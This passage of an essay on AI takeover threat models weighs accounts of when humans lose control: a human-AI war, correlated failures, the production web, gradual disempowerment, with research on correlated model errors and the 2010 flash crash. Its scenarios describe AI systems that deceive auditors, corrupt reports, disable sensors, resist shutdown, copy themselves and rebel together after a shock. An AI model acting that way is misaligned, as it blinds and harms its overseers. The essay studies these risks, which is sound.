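Suppose that AI systems and humans each have a 50 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 per cent of the resources. Each side can then expect 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 per cent of the original resources, from fighting, so both would do better with any agreement that gives the AI systems between 40 and 60 per cent. Because war destroys resources, even a side that is almost sure to lose can offer a deal that the other side prefers to fighting. If the AI systems had a 99 per cent chance of victory, they could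 expect about 79 per cent from war, so humans could offer them 80 per cent and keep the rest. Humans would lose this protection if the AI systems became so strong that they could win with almost no losses. Goldstein therefore limits the analysis to AI with roughly human-level power, and compares the extreme case to humans stepping on anthills.

Within that limit, Goldstein thinks there is a significant chance of war, for three main reasons. One is that the two sides may disagree about who would win. If the AI systems put their own chances at 80 per cent and the humans put theirs at 70, the AI systems will demand at least 64 per cent of the resources and the humans at least 56, a total of 120 per cent. Such disagreements are likely because AI abilities are hard to measure and there has never been a war of this kind to learn from. Some people may also assume that AI will always be docile and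 see no need to bargain.

Another reason is that AI systems would probably be getting stronger. Humans might refuse a fair agreement today because they expected the AI systems to demand better terms later, and might attack while they still had a good chance of winning. The AI systems could foresee this and attack first. Gradual change leaves some room for repeated bargaining, so Goldstein worries most about sudden jumps in ability. Some concessions would also shift the balance of power, such as accepting an off-switch, which would leave the AI systems weaker in every later dispute.

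Goldstein's remaining reason is that a war between humans and AI systems could become total even if neither side wanted that, because the two sides may lack shared limits. Human enemies often limit their wars by respecting borders or sparing civilians, and each side holds back because it expects the other to do the same. AI systems may have no civilians or territory for humans to spare in return, and their data centres may stand inside human cities.

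This analysis makes the critical point less clear-cut. A group of AI systems with an even chance of winning doesn't have a decisive strategic advantage, but it could still start a catastrophic war or frighten humans into starting one. People who didn't treat the situation as critical until a group was sure to win could be too late.

Goldstein suggests building AI systems with a wide range of designs to make it harder for them to act together, but also suggests that a democratic AI state might make war less likely. Such a state could negotiate for its members and hold them to an agreement, which separate systems could not do, but it would also give them the means to coordinate an attack.

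## The view that separate failures at the same time are critical

Humans could also lose control to AI systems that never communicate, if enough of them went wrong before people could recover from the first failures. People can obstruct a coalition by closing the private channels its members need to find each other and agree on a plan, but this doesn't stop systems from going wrong separately. On this view, the critical point comes when society could no longer survive many such failures within a short time.

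### Correlated automation failure

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, called this a "correlated automation failure". He imagines a world that has handed much of its economy, policing and defence to AI systems. Developers select these systems for good performance in training, but some of the systems may care about gaining influence rather than about the work. Such a system would still perform well, because people give more responsibility to systems that seem useful and harmless. It would look much like a system that wants what its developers want.

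Individual systems would fail badly from time to time. An automated company might run off with the money, or a law enforcement system might start seizing resources and resist attempts to shut it down. As long as people can recover from such failures, an influence-seeking system does best by cooperating. But once society depends on AI so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed at the same time, a system might gain more by securing influence for the period after a catastrophe than by continuing to cooperate.

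Christiano expects the catastrophe to come during a war, natural disaster, serious cyberattack or similar crisis, because society would first lose the ability to recover at a time when it was already weakened. The crisis would also cause a few AI systems to malfunction. Their failures would make conditions even less like those the other systems were trained on, so more would fail. Frightened people would probably make things worse.

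This account combines two kinds of failure. Some systems malfunction because conditions are unfamiliar, which can happen even if they have no ambitions. Others change their behaviour because they detect an opportunity. Testing systems in unfamiliar conditions would help to predict the first kind of failure, but a system prone to the second might pass every such test.

*How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023) compares the opportunists' situation to a revolt or coup. If one system misbehaves, the others can stop it or alert humans, so each system has reason to do what it expects the others to do, whether that is behaving or rebelling. A war could tip the balance toward rebellion by making problems harder for people to notice and correct. A few early defections could do the same by making a takeover look likely to succeed.

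Christiano doesn't consider reaching this stage a failure in itself. Even in his optimistic futures, AI systems could eventually take over if they all tried, but people let this happen only once they have good reason to think the systems won't. He called his conclusions speculative and put their likelihood in the tens of per cent. He also thought humanity would probably have survived if every deep-learning system had turned against it in February 2023, but that judgement is now nearly four years old.

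People may get little warning of a large failure, even if they hope to learn from smaller ones first. If they correct small failures well, there may be no medium-sized ones to alarm them, but a large one could still happen. They might also train systems not to repeat each failure they catch, and the systems might learn to avoid only the misbehaviour that people can catch.

In the discussion under *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman objected that Christiano's wording obscured the end result, in which AI systems control military forces that even a united humanity could not defeat. Christiano agreed that this would be the end result, but he expected failure to come sooner because there are easier ways to lose control than by losing a clean war. The critical point could therefore arrive before any group of AI systems was strong enough to defeat a united humanity. Shulman also suggested that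 the failure might be partial, with AI systems taking over the United States and China, for example, while Japan's AI systems remained under human control.

### Different owners, similar leanings

*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021) describes one possible reason why systems with different owners would all turn the same way. AI systems run factories, investment funds and armies in ways that people can no longer follow, so people judge the systems by results. Early on, a financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city because the drones can corrupt the messages coming out of it.

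People respond with more cameras, more audits and penalties for any trouble they discover later. The systems learn to make sure that nobody ever reports trouble, and for a long time the best way to do this is to prevent it. Eventually they can disable the sensors, seize the data centres and supply perfect reports forever, while stopping or killing any humans who try to intervene. This open seizure of control distinguishes the story from a slow loss of human influence in which no system seeks power.

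Christiano sees these systems as constant competitors, for instance over customers, rather than as a single team. But many of them would do well by their own standards if humans saw only good news, so they would tend to bring that about with or without explicit coordination. An inspector AI could expose the others for a reward if people understood its evidence, so the story requires plans that people can't recognise as dangerous even when an AI explains the risks. By then people have also heard so many false alarms that they ignore the real ones.

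Christiano presents this as a pessimistic scenario, in which alignment is harder than he expects and people have less time to work on it. But part of the mechanism is ordinary, since companies that reward their systems for similar measured results could give them all a similar reason to tamper with the measurements.

### Days apart or months apart

Carlsmith's two kinds of correlation advantage concern how close together the failures must be. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* describes a case in which one agent escapes from its developer and copies itself across server farms in one country. Later, another agent does the same elsewhere. It may not know that the first exists, and the two might even be enemies. If this happens often enough and people can't contain it, humans could lose all power without any agent planning it, so the advantage is "strategic" only in a loose sense.

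If the escapes are six months apart, people may have regained full control before the second one, but if they are a few days apart, people face both at once. Only the short-term advantage, not the long-term one, depends on failures coming close together.

Carlsmith thinks the short-term advantage is even harder to avoid than a coordination advantage, because keeping the agents apart isn't enough to prevent it. The long-term advantage is easier to avoid, since people have more time to notice and correct each failure, but it is more dangerous where it exists, because even loosely related failures would be enough. A society that could not survive failures spread over six months presumably could not survive the same failures within a week. It would therefore reach the short-term advantage first, and the first critical try would begin at that point.

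The danger depends on how short the period is. If disaster required every agent to act at exactly the same moment, it would be very unlikely without communication. One commenter under the essay suggests, however, that almost any outside event could prompt many agents to begin as soon as they noticed it.

Carlsmith describes two kinds of trigger. A war, natural disaster or breakdown of social order could make a grab for power more likely to succeed, and so more attractive to many agents at once. One agent's visible attempt could have the same effect. It might cause enough disruption to give the others an opening. They might also fear being worse off once humans had caught the first agent, or want a share of the gains if it won. Agents that join a rebellion already under way are starting to coordinate, even if they never exchanged a message beforehand, so this view isn't clearly separate from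 the group view.

### The arithmetic of a common shock

An invented example shows how much a shared trigger can matter. Suppose there are five families of AI systems, each with a 5 per cent chance of seeking power in a given month, and that disaster follows if at least three do so. If the families are independent, the chance of exactly three is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.11 per cent, and the chance of at least three is about 0.12 per cent.

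Now suppose that each month has a 4 per cent chance of a shock that raises every family's probability to 90 per cent. For the average to stay at 5 per cent, the probability in months without a shock must be about 1.5 per cent. When a shock comes, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least three families seek power. The overall risk is therefore about 4 per cent a month, some 34 times higher than before, although each family is no more likely to seek power on average. If the shock raised each family's probability only to 50 per cent, the risk would still be about 2 per cent.

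Testing the families in quiet months would be misleading. Someone who measured a 1.5 per cent chance of failure for each family and assumed the failures were independent would put the monthly risk of disaster at about 1 in 33,000.

The risk also depends on how quickly people can regain control of a family. The next table again assumes that families are independent and that each has a 5 per cent chance of going wrong each month. It also assumes that disaster requires three to go wrong within the time it takes to correct one.

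| Time needed to correct a failure | Chance that a given family fails in that time | Chance that at least three fail in that time |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.17% | About 1 in 20 million |
| One month | 5% | 0.12% |
| Six months | 26% | 12% |

Fast correction almost eliminates the danger from unrelated failures. It helps much less against a shock that makes the families fail within hours of each other, since people would have to act before the third one failed. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but some evidence exists on how similar AI systems' failures are and how quickly people can halt a cascade.

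### Do models from different developers fail alike?

Researchers can measure whether different models make the same mistakes, though they have no record of simultaneous AI rebellions to study. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions. It reports how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On the first leaderboard this happened 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for random choices among the wrong options. On the second, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

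Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions both missed, although nobody had publicly stated any connection between them.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well applicants' CVs fitted various jobs, then simulated a market in which each firm used a randomly chosen model and interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview, but with the models' ratings, around 20 per cent got none. Some of these people may have been weak applicants, so shared error may not explain the whole difference.

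Two accurate models will often agree just because both are right. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) corrected for this with the formula (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement). A score of 0 means two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its band. The more capable models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of the trend.

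Choosing models from different families may therefore offer less protection than it seems to. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied 15 models from five families and measured how often two models both accepted the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the joint rate is

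*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The joint rate has two parts, the overlap expected by chance and the overlap due to correlation. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgements from their internal activity, the correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but the joint rate fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another way of reading the internal activity, the joint rate rose slightly.

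Correlation matters more when failures are rare. If two families each fail 5 per cent of the time, the same drop in correlation would reduce their joint failures from about 2.0 to 1.5 per cent, a cut of a quarter rather than a tenth. That is still six times the rate if the families failed independently.

Data on pairs of systems also can't show how often three or more fail together. Suppose three systems each fail half the time, with no correlation between any two of them. If they are fully independent, all three fail together one time in eight. If the only possible outcomes are that exactly one fails or all three do, all three fail together one time in four. If the only possible outcomes are that none fails or exactly two do, the three never all fail together.

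Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a gap of this kind among 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent, whereas a standard calculation from the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3 per cent. Seventeen problems is a small number, but even the lower end of Chen's 95 per cent range, 3.0 per cent, is above the prediction. A danger that affects every system at once could likewise be worse than comparisons between pairs suggest.

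The correlation between different models' errors varies a good deal with the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and reports an average error correlation of 0.77, with 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Earlier research put the usual range among human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which covers 62 tasks, reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini models from the same two developers, but an average of 0.90 among a group of other models.

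### Why shared mistakes say little about motives

Models can give the same wrong answer, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, for reasons unrelated to their goals. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tests models on rough numerical estimates and reports a correlation of 0.83 between different models' errors, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme values. Similar training text, features of the questions and mistakes in the answer key could all produce such a correlation, although mistakes in the key turned out to be a minor factor. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that agreement on multiple-choice questions also depends on the options and on how tempting the wrong ones are.

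A model also gains nothing by choosing the wrong option in a quiz. Whether it would seek power depends on its goals and whether it sees an opportunity, and these tests vary neither. Low correlations would not be very reassuring either, because two models could know different things and still have learned the same goal from similar rewards, as the systems do in Christiano's 2021 story. Better evidence would come from giving several developers' models the same opportunity to gain power and recording which took it.

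Shared mistakes are more relevant to the malfunctions in Christiano's account, and to whether anyone would notice a failure in time. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrate models that are less accurate, partly because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that a human operator can mistake such a failure for successful checking, since every system agrees. Safety methods can have the same problem. Developers often combine several imperfect methods so that each can catch what the others miss, but Dung and Mai argue that how well this works depends on how independently the methods fail. If AI monitors share the blind spots of the systems they watch, people could take months to notice a failure they might otherwise have caught in a day.

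### How quickly people can halt a cascade

In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, automated systems made one another's behaviour worse. American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about 36 minutes. According to WatersTechnology's *SEC-CFTC Find Flash-Crash Smoking Gun*, a fund manager had set a program to sell 75,000 E-mini futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index in 20 minutes.

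The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes how high-frequency traders, whose computers trade at great speed, bought the contracts it was selling for nine minutes and then sold heavily for three. Their selling increased the volume, so the program sold faster. For the next minute and a half, the high-frequency traders mostly traded contracts with each other because there were too few other buyers.

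At 2:45:28 p.m., the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but could not complete them (Institute for Financial Markets [IFM], 2011). Buyers returned and prices began to recover. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program that started the cascade went on selling until 2:51. The pause therefore stopped the cascade without anyone having to repair the program.

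*The Flash Crash*, an analysis of detailed trading records, concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded that day as they had on the three days before. Their programs, which were harmless in normal conditions, did not have to malfunction to become part of a cascade when conditions changed.

The automatic pause came about thirteen minutes after the heavy selling began. The two responsible regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, released their findings on 30 September, as listed in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. That was almost five months later, so people could not have relied on understanding the problem before stopping it.

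None of the circuit breakers meant to halt the whole market was triggered, according to the official findings quoted in Benzinga's *SEC Report*. The SEC then worked with the exchanges on pauses for individual shares. An official advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well, but FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports the committee's concern that it might be too short if major news hit the market.

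The comparison with AI is closest for malfunctions that spread from one system to another. The exchange could stop E-mini trading because the trades went through its own computers and no program was trying to evade the pause. AI systems that sought power, however, could be running in many companies and countries, and might copy themselves elsewhere or attack the safeguards first.

The market also recovered because there were still willing buyers once the pause ended. After a correlated AI failure, people would need enough trustworthy systems to take over the work, or would have to manage without them. Christiano finds it hard to see how people could manage without AI unless they had already made a large and possibly very expensive effort to depend on it less.

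## The view that control is lost through a gradual process

Humans might also lose control gradually, without any AI system trying to take it and without a sudden breakdown, such as many automated systems failing at once. Companies, governments and households could each hand a little more work to AI for sensible reasons, until people no longer had enough influence to reverse the change. It is therefore hard to say what the critical try would be, or who would be making it.

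### Processes that don't depend on who carries them out

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes several ways humanity could die out without any single person, company or AI system causing it. Each involves what he calls a robust agent-agnostic process. "Robust" means the process tends to continue when someone disturbs it, and "agent-agnostic" means it makes little difference who carries out which step.

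A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one walker wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The people in front choose the route, but others can take their place and the group will still arrive. Talking the whole group out of going might be easier than keeping one friend away from the restaurant.

Critch's main example is the "production web". Technology companies start selling software that can manage a business, and firms that use it make faster and better deals than firms that don't. Largely automated companies in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing begin to trade with each other, and eventually they need nothing from outside. Their human workers leave with generous retirement packages. Goods become so cheap and plentiful that nobody can show a court any harm to consumers. By the time people agree that the companies are not serving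 their long-term interests, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them. The companies then use up or destroy things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then tells the story again with the steps in a different order. In the first version, companies automate their managers, and one company later develops software that replaces engineers. In the second, software replaces the engineers first and then leads to automated managers. Both versions end the same way because either first step leaves a company with a fast automated part and a slow human part, and it can overtake its rivals by automating the slow part too. It also doesn't matter which company moves first, since a firm that holds back loses business to one that doesn't.

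The same goes for banks and governments. In one version, the companies switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, while in another the banks automate to keep up. Some governments demand detailed reports on what the companies are doing, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so the strict ones relax their rules or lose importance.

Critch concludes that aligning or shutting down a particular AI system may not be enough, and that people would also have to reduce the competitive pressure. He doesn't claim to know what level of pressure would be tolerable. The stories are good evidence that the order of events doesn't matter as long as the pressure lasts, but much weaker evidence that the pressure would last once people could see where it was leading.

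### Why institutions might stop serving people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures stay reasonably good for people today partly because people deliberately control them, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but mostly because these institutions can't function without people. We tend to overlook this dependence because we have never seen an economy or a state that could do without us.

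Businesses make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of national output, and for over a century about 60 per cent of output has gone to pay for labour. If AI does the work more cheaply, people lose their wages and businesses have less reason to make what people want. This change can begin before AI can do the work, because firms and students have little reason to invest in skills that they expect machines to take over.

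States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that badly mistreats its population risks losing revenue, and its police may refuse orders or stand aside during a revolt. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to today's "rentier states", which draw much of their income from oil or other resources and so depend less on their citizens. Automated police and surveillance would also remove the threat of revolt, since they could detect and stop an uprising before it began.

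Culture is the least obvious case. Ideas have always needed human minds to spread, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and pass on ideas could keep such an ideology going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a moody character called Sydney. People wrote about it so much that descriptions of Sydney entered the training data of later models, and an unrelated model from Meta would take on the same character after a few lines of prompting.

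These institutions may not hold each other in check, because each loss of influence would make the next harder to resist. If people lost their wages, for example, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on the state for money while the state depended less on their taxes, which would give it more power over them. Companies that profit from automation could also spend part of their profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

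The result could be mild or severe. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even grow richer, but have less and less say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food, land and energy because AI-run businesses can outbid them. Both outcomes could occur even if every AI system obeyed its owner, so aligning each system with its developer's intentions would not be enough to prevent them.

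### Would aligned companies let it happen?

Christiano disputed this last point in an exchange with Critch in the comments under the production web post. He argued that the companies in the story are misaligned in the ordinary sense. In his view, a company that served its shareholders could automate completely, join the same network of trades and produce as efficiently as any other, and still hand over the proceeds when its owners asked for them. If food and oxygen were running short, it would work to secure them, and an automated chief executive that saw disaster coming would explain this to the board. He thought competition could explain how much the companies produce but not why their shareholders die, which would require an alignment failure.

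Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. He imagines a board that meets its automated chief executive regularly to correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without them, even after the system warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well. Every board would prefer that all boards kept the meetings, but they fail to agree to do so, and antitrust law may hinder such an agreement. Small departures also add up. If each of a million decisions independently has a 99.99 per cent chance of being acceptable, the chance that all of them are acceptable is practically zero.

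Christiano answered that a system which keeps the board happy while drifting away from what the board really wants is a central example of misalignment. This part of the dispute is mostly about terminology, since both sides accept that the board might give up some control for speed. Their substantive disagreement is about how much speed the board would gain. If looking after people puts a company at only a slight disadvantage, boards can insist on it, but if the disadvantage is large, companies whose boards insist will fall behind.

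Christiano thinks the disadvantage is tiny, and illustrates this with savings. Suppose the world on average reinvests 99 per cent of its income, and one owner reinvests only 95 per cent and spends the rest on human needs. He estimated that this owner's share of the world economy would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the share of income reinvested, and everyone earns the same return, the owner's share falls by closer to a third.

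| Income the owner reinvests | Growth in the owner's wealth | Owner's share of the world economy, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000-fold | 100% |
| 95% | About 6,900-fold | 69% |
| 80% | About 1,700-fold | 17% |
| 50% | About 105-fold | 1% |

The table supports Christiano as long as human needs take only a few per cent of income. Even the owner in the last row ends up about 105 times richer but has almost no influence left, and so is disempowered in relative terms only. But the calculation assumes that property stays secure, and Christiano expects war and expropriation to matter far more than differences in saving.

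Carl Shulman added that the leading powers already regulate companies and invade small countries over much less than human extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, leaders would be warned that unregulated competition was about to kill them, and only a handful of governments would have to agree in order to force a slowdown. Critch was less confident. He gave at least a 10 per cent chance that competition between two or more cultures would lead them to give up control this century until humans died out, and at most about a 3 per cent chance of a takeover by a single power. Kulveit and colleagues report that in 2024 he put the chance that humanity gradually cedes the Earth to AI and dies out as a result at 50 per cent. These are personal judgements, and the large rise between them is a reason not to rely heavily on either.

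Shulman's argument is a strong objection to the extreme ending, in which everybody can see that death is close. It is less reassuring about a slow decline in which people stay comfortable, because an honest adviser can only report the danger, and a leader may still prefer growth this year. Christiano's argument also depends on who owns the companies, because a perfectly aligned company serves its shareholders, and someone who owns no shares and can no longer sell their labour has no claim on it.

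### Could people live well without power?

Another objection accepts that humans may lose influence but denies that this has to be a disaster. In a discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, one critic compares humanity to the European aristocracy, which lost its dominance during the Industrial Revolution. Many aristocrats went on living well, and most other people gained. The critic argues that humans could likewise own land and investments, trade with AI systems, and rely on legal protection. Each of us is already helpless against everyone else combined, and we don't normally live in fear of this. The critic adds that AI systems might themselves deserve moral consideration, in which case a flourishing AI civilisation would also have value.

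Others in the discussion doubted that the law would hold. Chimpanzees could not have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their forests. A person is safe among stronger people partly because courts and police depend on the cooperation of ordinary people, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that dependence to disappear. Human investors might also earn lower returns than AI systems. Given the table's assumptions, an owner who reinvested as much as everyone else but earned half the return would end up with about 1 per cent of their original share.

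The aristocracy is an awkward example for the critic. Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who uses English landowners to show that owning capital does not preserve power during rapid growth, since they started far ahead and still lost out to entrepreneurs. This is compatible with the critic's use of the example, because aristocrats lost their power but kept their comforts. However, they lived under a state that still needed human beings.

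Kulveit and colleagues think people could still intervene in this process today, for instance by taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of important decisions or giving everyone an AI delegate to argue for their interests. But they expect restrictions to be mostly stopgaps, since a country that gives up some growth may become weaker than one that doesn't. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the whole process. That described the field fairly in early 2025, but the lack of a plan is only modest evidence that none is possible.

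### What it means for humanity to have control

To say that control can fade gradually, we need to define it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable, but not already certain to come about, and then to achieve them reliably. This differs from control over AI, because people might command every AI system and still not get what they need, or get it from systems they don't directly command.

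The definition applies to individuals and to any group that has some way of deciding what it wants. Chin and colleagues list four requirements, and the production web shows how humanity could fail to meet each of them.

| Requirement | How humanity could fail it in the production web |
|---|---|
| Setting goals and changing them | Each board sets goals for its company, but the boards can't agree on a goal for everyone. |
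| A working loop of observing, deciding and acting | Regulators can't follow the companies' trades, so they don't know what to correct. |
| Enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way | Governments can't shut the companies down without a civil war. |
| Goals that fit together at different levels | Each company's production goals conflict with human survival. |

Control is also relative to who has it and at what level. A board could fully control its company's output while humanity loses control of its water supply. People could lose a minor kind of control, such as the ability to repair their own cars, and keep more important kinds. Chin and colleagues also point out that humans can lose control without AI gaining it, because disruption alone may be enough. On their definition, such losses have long been possible and don't require anything close to superintelligence.

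This makes the definition useful for describing a gradual loss, but it does not identify a critical point. For that, somebody still has to decide which goals matter so much that losing the ability to achieve them would be a catastrophe. Feeding everyone would surely be among them, and so would keeping the ability to change course later. Beyond that, people disagree about their goals now, and a commenter under *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* asks whether any group of humans has the kind of control we fear losing. If none does, it may be more accurate to describe the danger as a failure to gain control.

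### A point of no return without a try

A point of no return is the moment after which humans can no longer regain control. A try is an action, such as switching on a system that could take over. The two coincide if a hostile system takes control as soon as it is switched on, but they can be years apart. People could run a dangerous system whose motives happen to be harmless and keep the ability to shut it down. They could also pass a point of no return on a day when nobody did anything unusual.

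Suppose a country needs 4,000 engineers who can run its power grid without AI. It has 10,000, but it stops training new ones because AI does the job better, and a tenth of those remaining leave each year. The number falls below 4,000 in the ninth year. If training takes five years, the country has to start again in the fourth year to avoid a gap, when it still has almost 6,800 engineers and no visible problem. It could still recover after a gap, though with more difficulty, until it lost the last people who could teach the work. That loss would be the point of no return for this skill, and the country would have reached it without any AI system trying to take control.

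We can date these moments only because the example includes the numbers. If 15 per cent of the engineers left each year instead of 10, the shortage would begin in the sixth year, and training would have to restart within about eight months. A real society depends on thousands of skills, and on political will, which is harder to measure than the number of engineers. Kulveit and colleagues leave the location of the thresholds as an open research question. They suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of laws.

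Some familiar measures, such as wages, could be misleading. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model, inspired by earlier economic simulations, in which AI takes over all tasks within a fixed time. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete, so people who used them as a warning sign would be most reassured shortly before the collapse.

Hindsight would help to date a gradual loss of control, but historians might still disagree about the year. The commenter titotal, responding to *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, argues that we can never reliably tell in advance that a try is critical, and can only learn that one was not, when an AI system rebels and loses. Gradual loss has a similar asymmetry. If people try to reduce their dependence on AI and succeed, they had not passed the point of no return, but failure could mean either that they had passed it or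 that they had not tried hard enough.

In 2024, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguished two types of existential risk, or risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. In the decisive type, an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligence does the damage. In the accumulative type, many smaller harms weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. That collapse would happen at a particular time, but society might easily have survived the same trigger ten years earlier, and preventing it would only postpone the collapse until the next shock.

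Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, offers the 2010 flash crash as a precedent for this pattern, because it followed years of the market moving to automated trading. The comparison supports the idea that slow changes can make a sudden failure possible, but it does not show that the failure would be irreversible, because prices recovered the same day. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, human influence could also keep shrinking without any trigger or collapse.

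### Starting something that people won't stop

Another commenter under *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* proposes keeping the idea of a critical try, but defining it as the start of a new process that people are unlikely to stop even if it goes badly, whether because they can't or because they won't. The process must have a significant chance of going badly, and this must greatly raise the odds of catastrophe. No AI system needs a decisive strategic advantage when the process begins. The commenter expects that increasingly capable AI will first favour arrangements with less human control, and that AI systems will gain such an advantage only later, as a result.

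Another commenter, Linch, separates the two ideas for a similar reason. People might make unaligned AI essential to the world economy and realise only five years later that they could not undo it. The earlier decision would then have been the critical try, even if they had made sure that AI could never win a military coup.

This definition works well when someone makes an identifiable decision. Critch describes a "flash war" in which two countries each prepare to answer any detected attack with total destruction. One country's detection system malfunctions and everyone dies, whether the machines launch the weapons or human officers launch them on the machines' advice. Setting up the arrangement would be the critical try, and each government could in principle recognise this beforehand.

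The production web fits less well because thousands of boards each make a small decision, and no single decision starts the process. If the whole transition counts as one try, that try would last for decades and people could change their approach along the way. "Won't stop" is a forecast of how voters, companies and governments will behave, and an early disaster could change their minds.

The commenter who proposed this definition later suggested measuring control by the effort and money people must spend to have a given chance of keeping some important property of a system, such as its safety. This measure suits a gradual process better. People lose control as the required effort and money rise steeply or become more than they can provide. In the example of the power grid, going without AI takes almost no effort or money in the first year, requires five years of training once there are too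 few engineers, and may be impossible once the teachers have gone. There may be no single critical moment in this process, but recovery still takes more effort and money the longer people wait.

In a further reply under *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, a commenter objects that these definitions all refer to what "we" start or stop, when no group can ensure that nobody in the world pursues a given line of research. The International Atomic Energy Agency comes closest, but it relies mainly on controlling access to physical materials. The commenter who proposed the definition answers that nobody needs to create a new power that can overrule everyone else, because a broad group of people already holds that much power collectively and needs to be persuaded to use it well. By Kulveit and colleagues' account, this group loses some of its power with each job it hands over to AI.

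## The view that there is no first critical try

The idea of a first critical try may be of little use if people can lose control over decades and nobody can say which decision was fatal. Sceptics of the idea mostly accept that AI could disempower humanity, but they doubt that the danger is concentrated in a single first attempt, or that describing it that way is informative.

### First try or last try

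In June 2024 the charity Founders Pledge published a guide for donors, *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Barnes, 2024). The guide warned that developers must specify the right objective for a powerful AI system, and get the system to adopt it, on the first try. Matthew Barnett disputed this three days later in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum.

If "first try" means the first general AI system, Barnett thinks the claim is wrong because the first general systems are weak. The systems of 2024 were already fairly general but nowhere near able to disempower anyone, and their abilities were growing step by step, though quickly. He therefore expected people to make and learn from many attempts at alignment before AI systems, "either individually or collectively", became more powerful than the rest of humanity.

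If "first critical try" means the last system people build before they lose power, Barnett thinks "last try" would be a better name. AI would probably do much of the research behind such a system, so he also finds it unclear to what extent the try would be humanity's. The phrase could also mean that people can't take AI back once they have deployed it widely, but Barnett replies that the same is true of electricity and the internet.

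Barnett's argument works against anyone who expects the first general AI to be fatal. But Yudkowsky's claim is about the first AI past a dangerous level, and the two-hundredth general AI could still be the first one able to take over. The phrase "last try" is also accurate only if the try fails, because if the first systems able to take over are harmless, people will survive and build more.

In the discussion under Yudkowsky's 2026 essay, Daniel Kokotajlo treats "first" as a matter of degree. Launching a rocket into orbit when nothing has ever reached space is very much a first try, while sending new astronauts up in a capsule identical to ten that have come back safely is hardly one. Barnett expects many earlier attempts, but on this account they would help only to the extent that they resembled the dangerous one.

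### Does "one shot" add anything?

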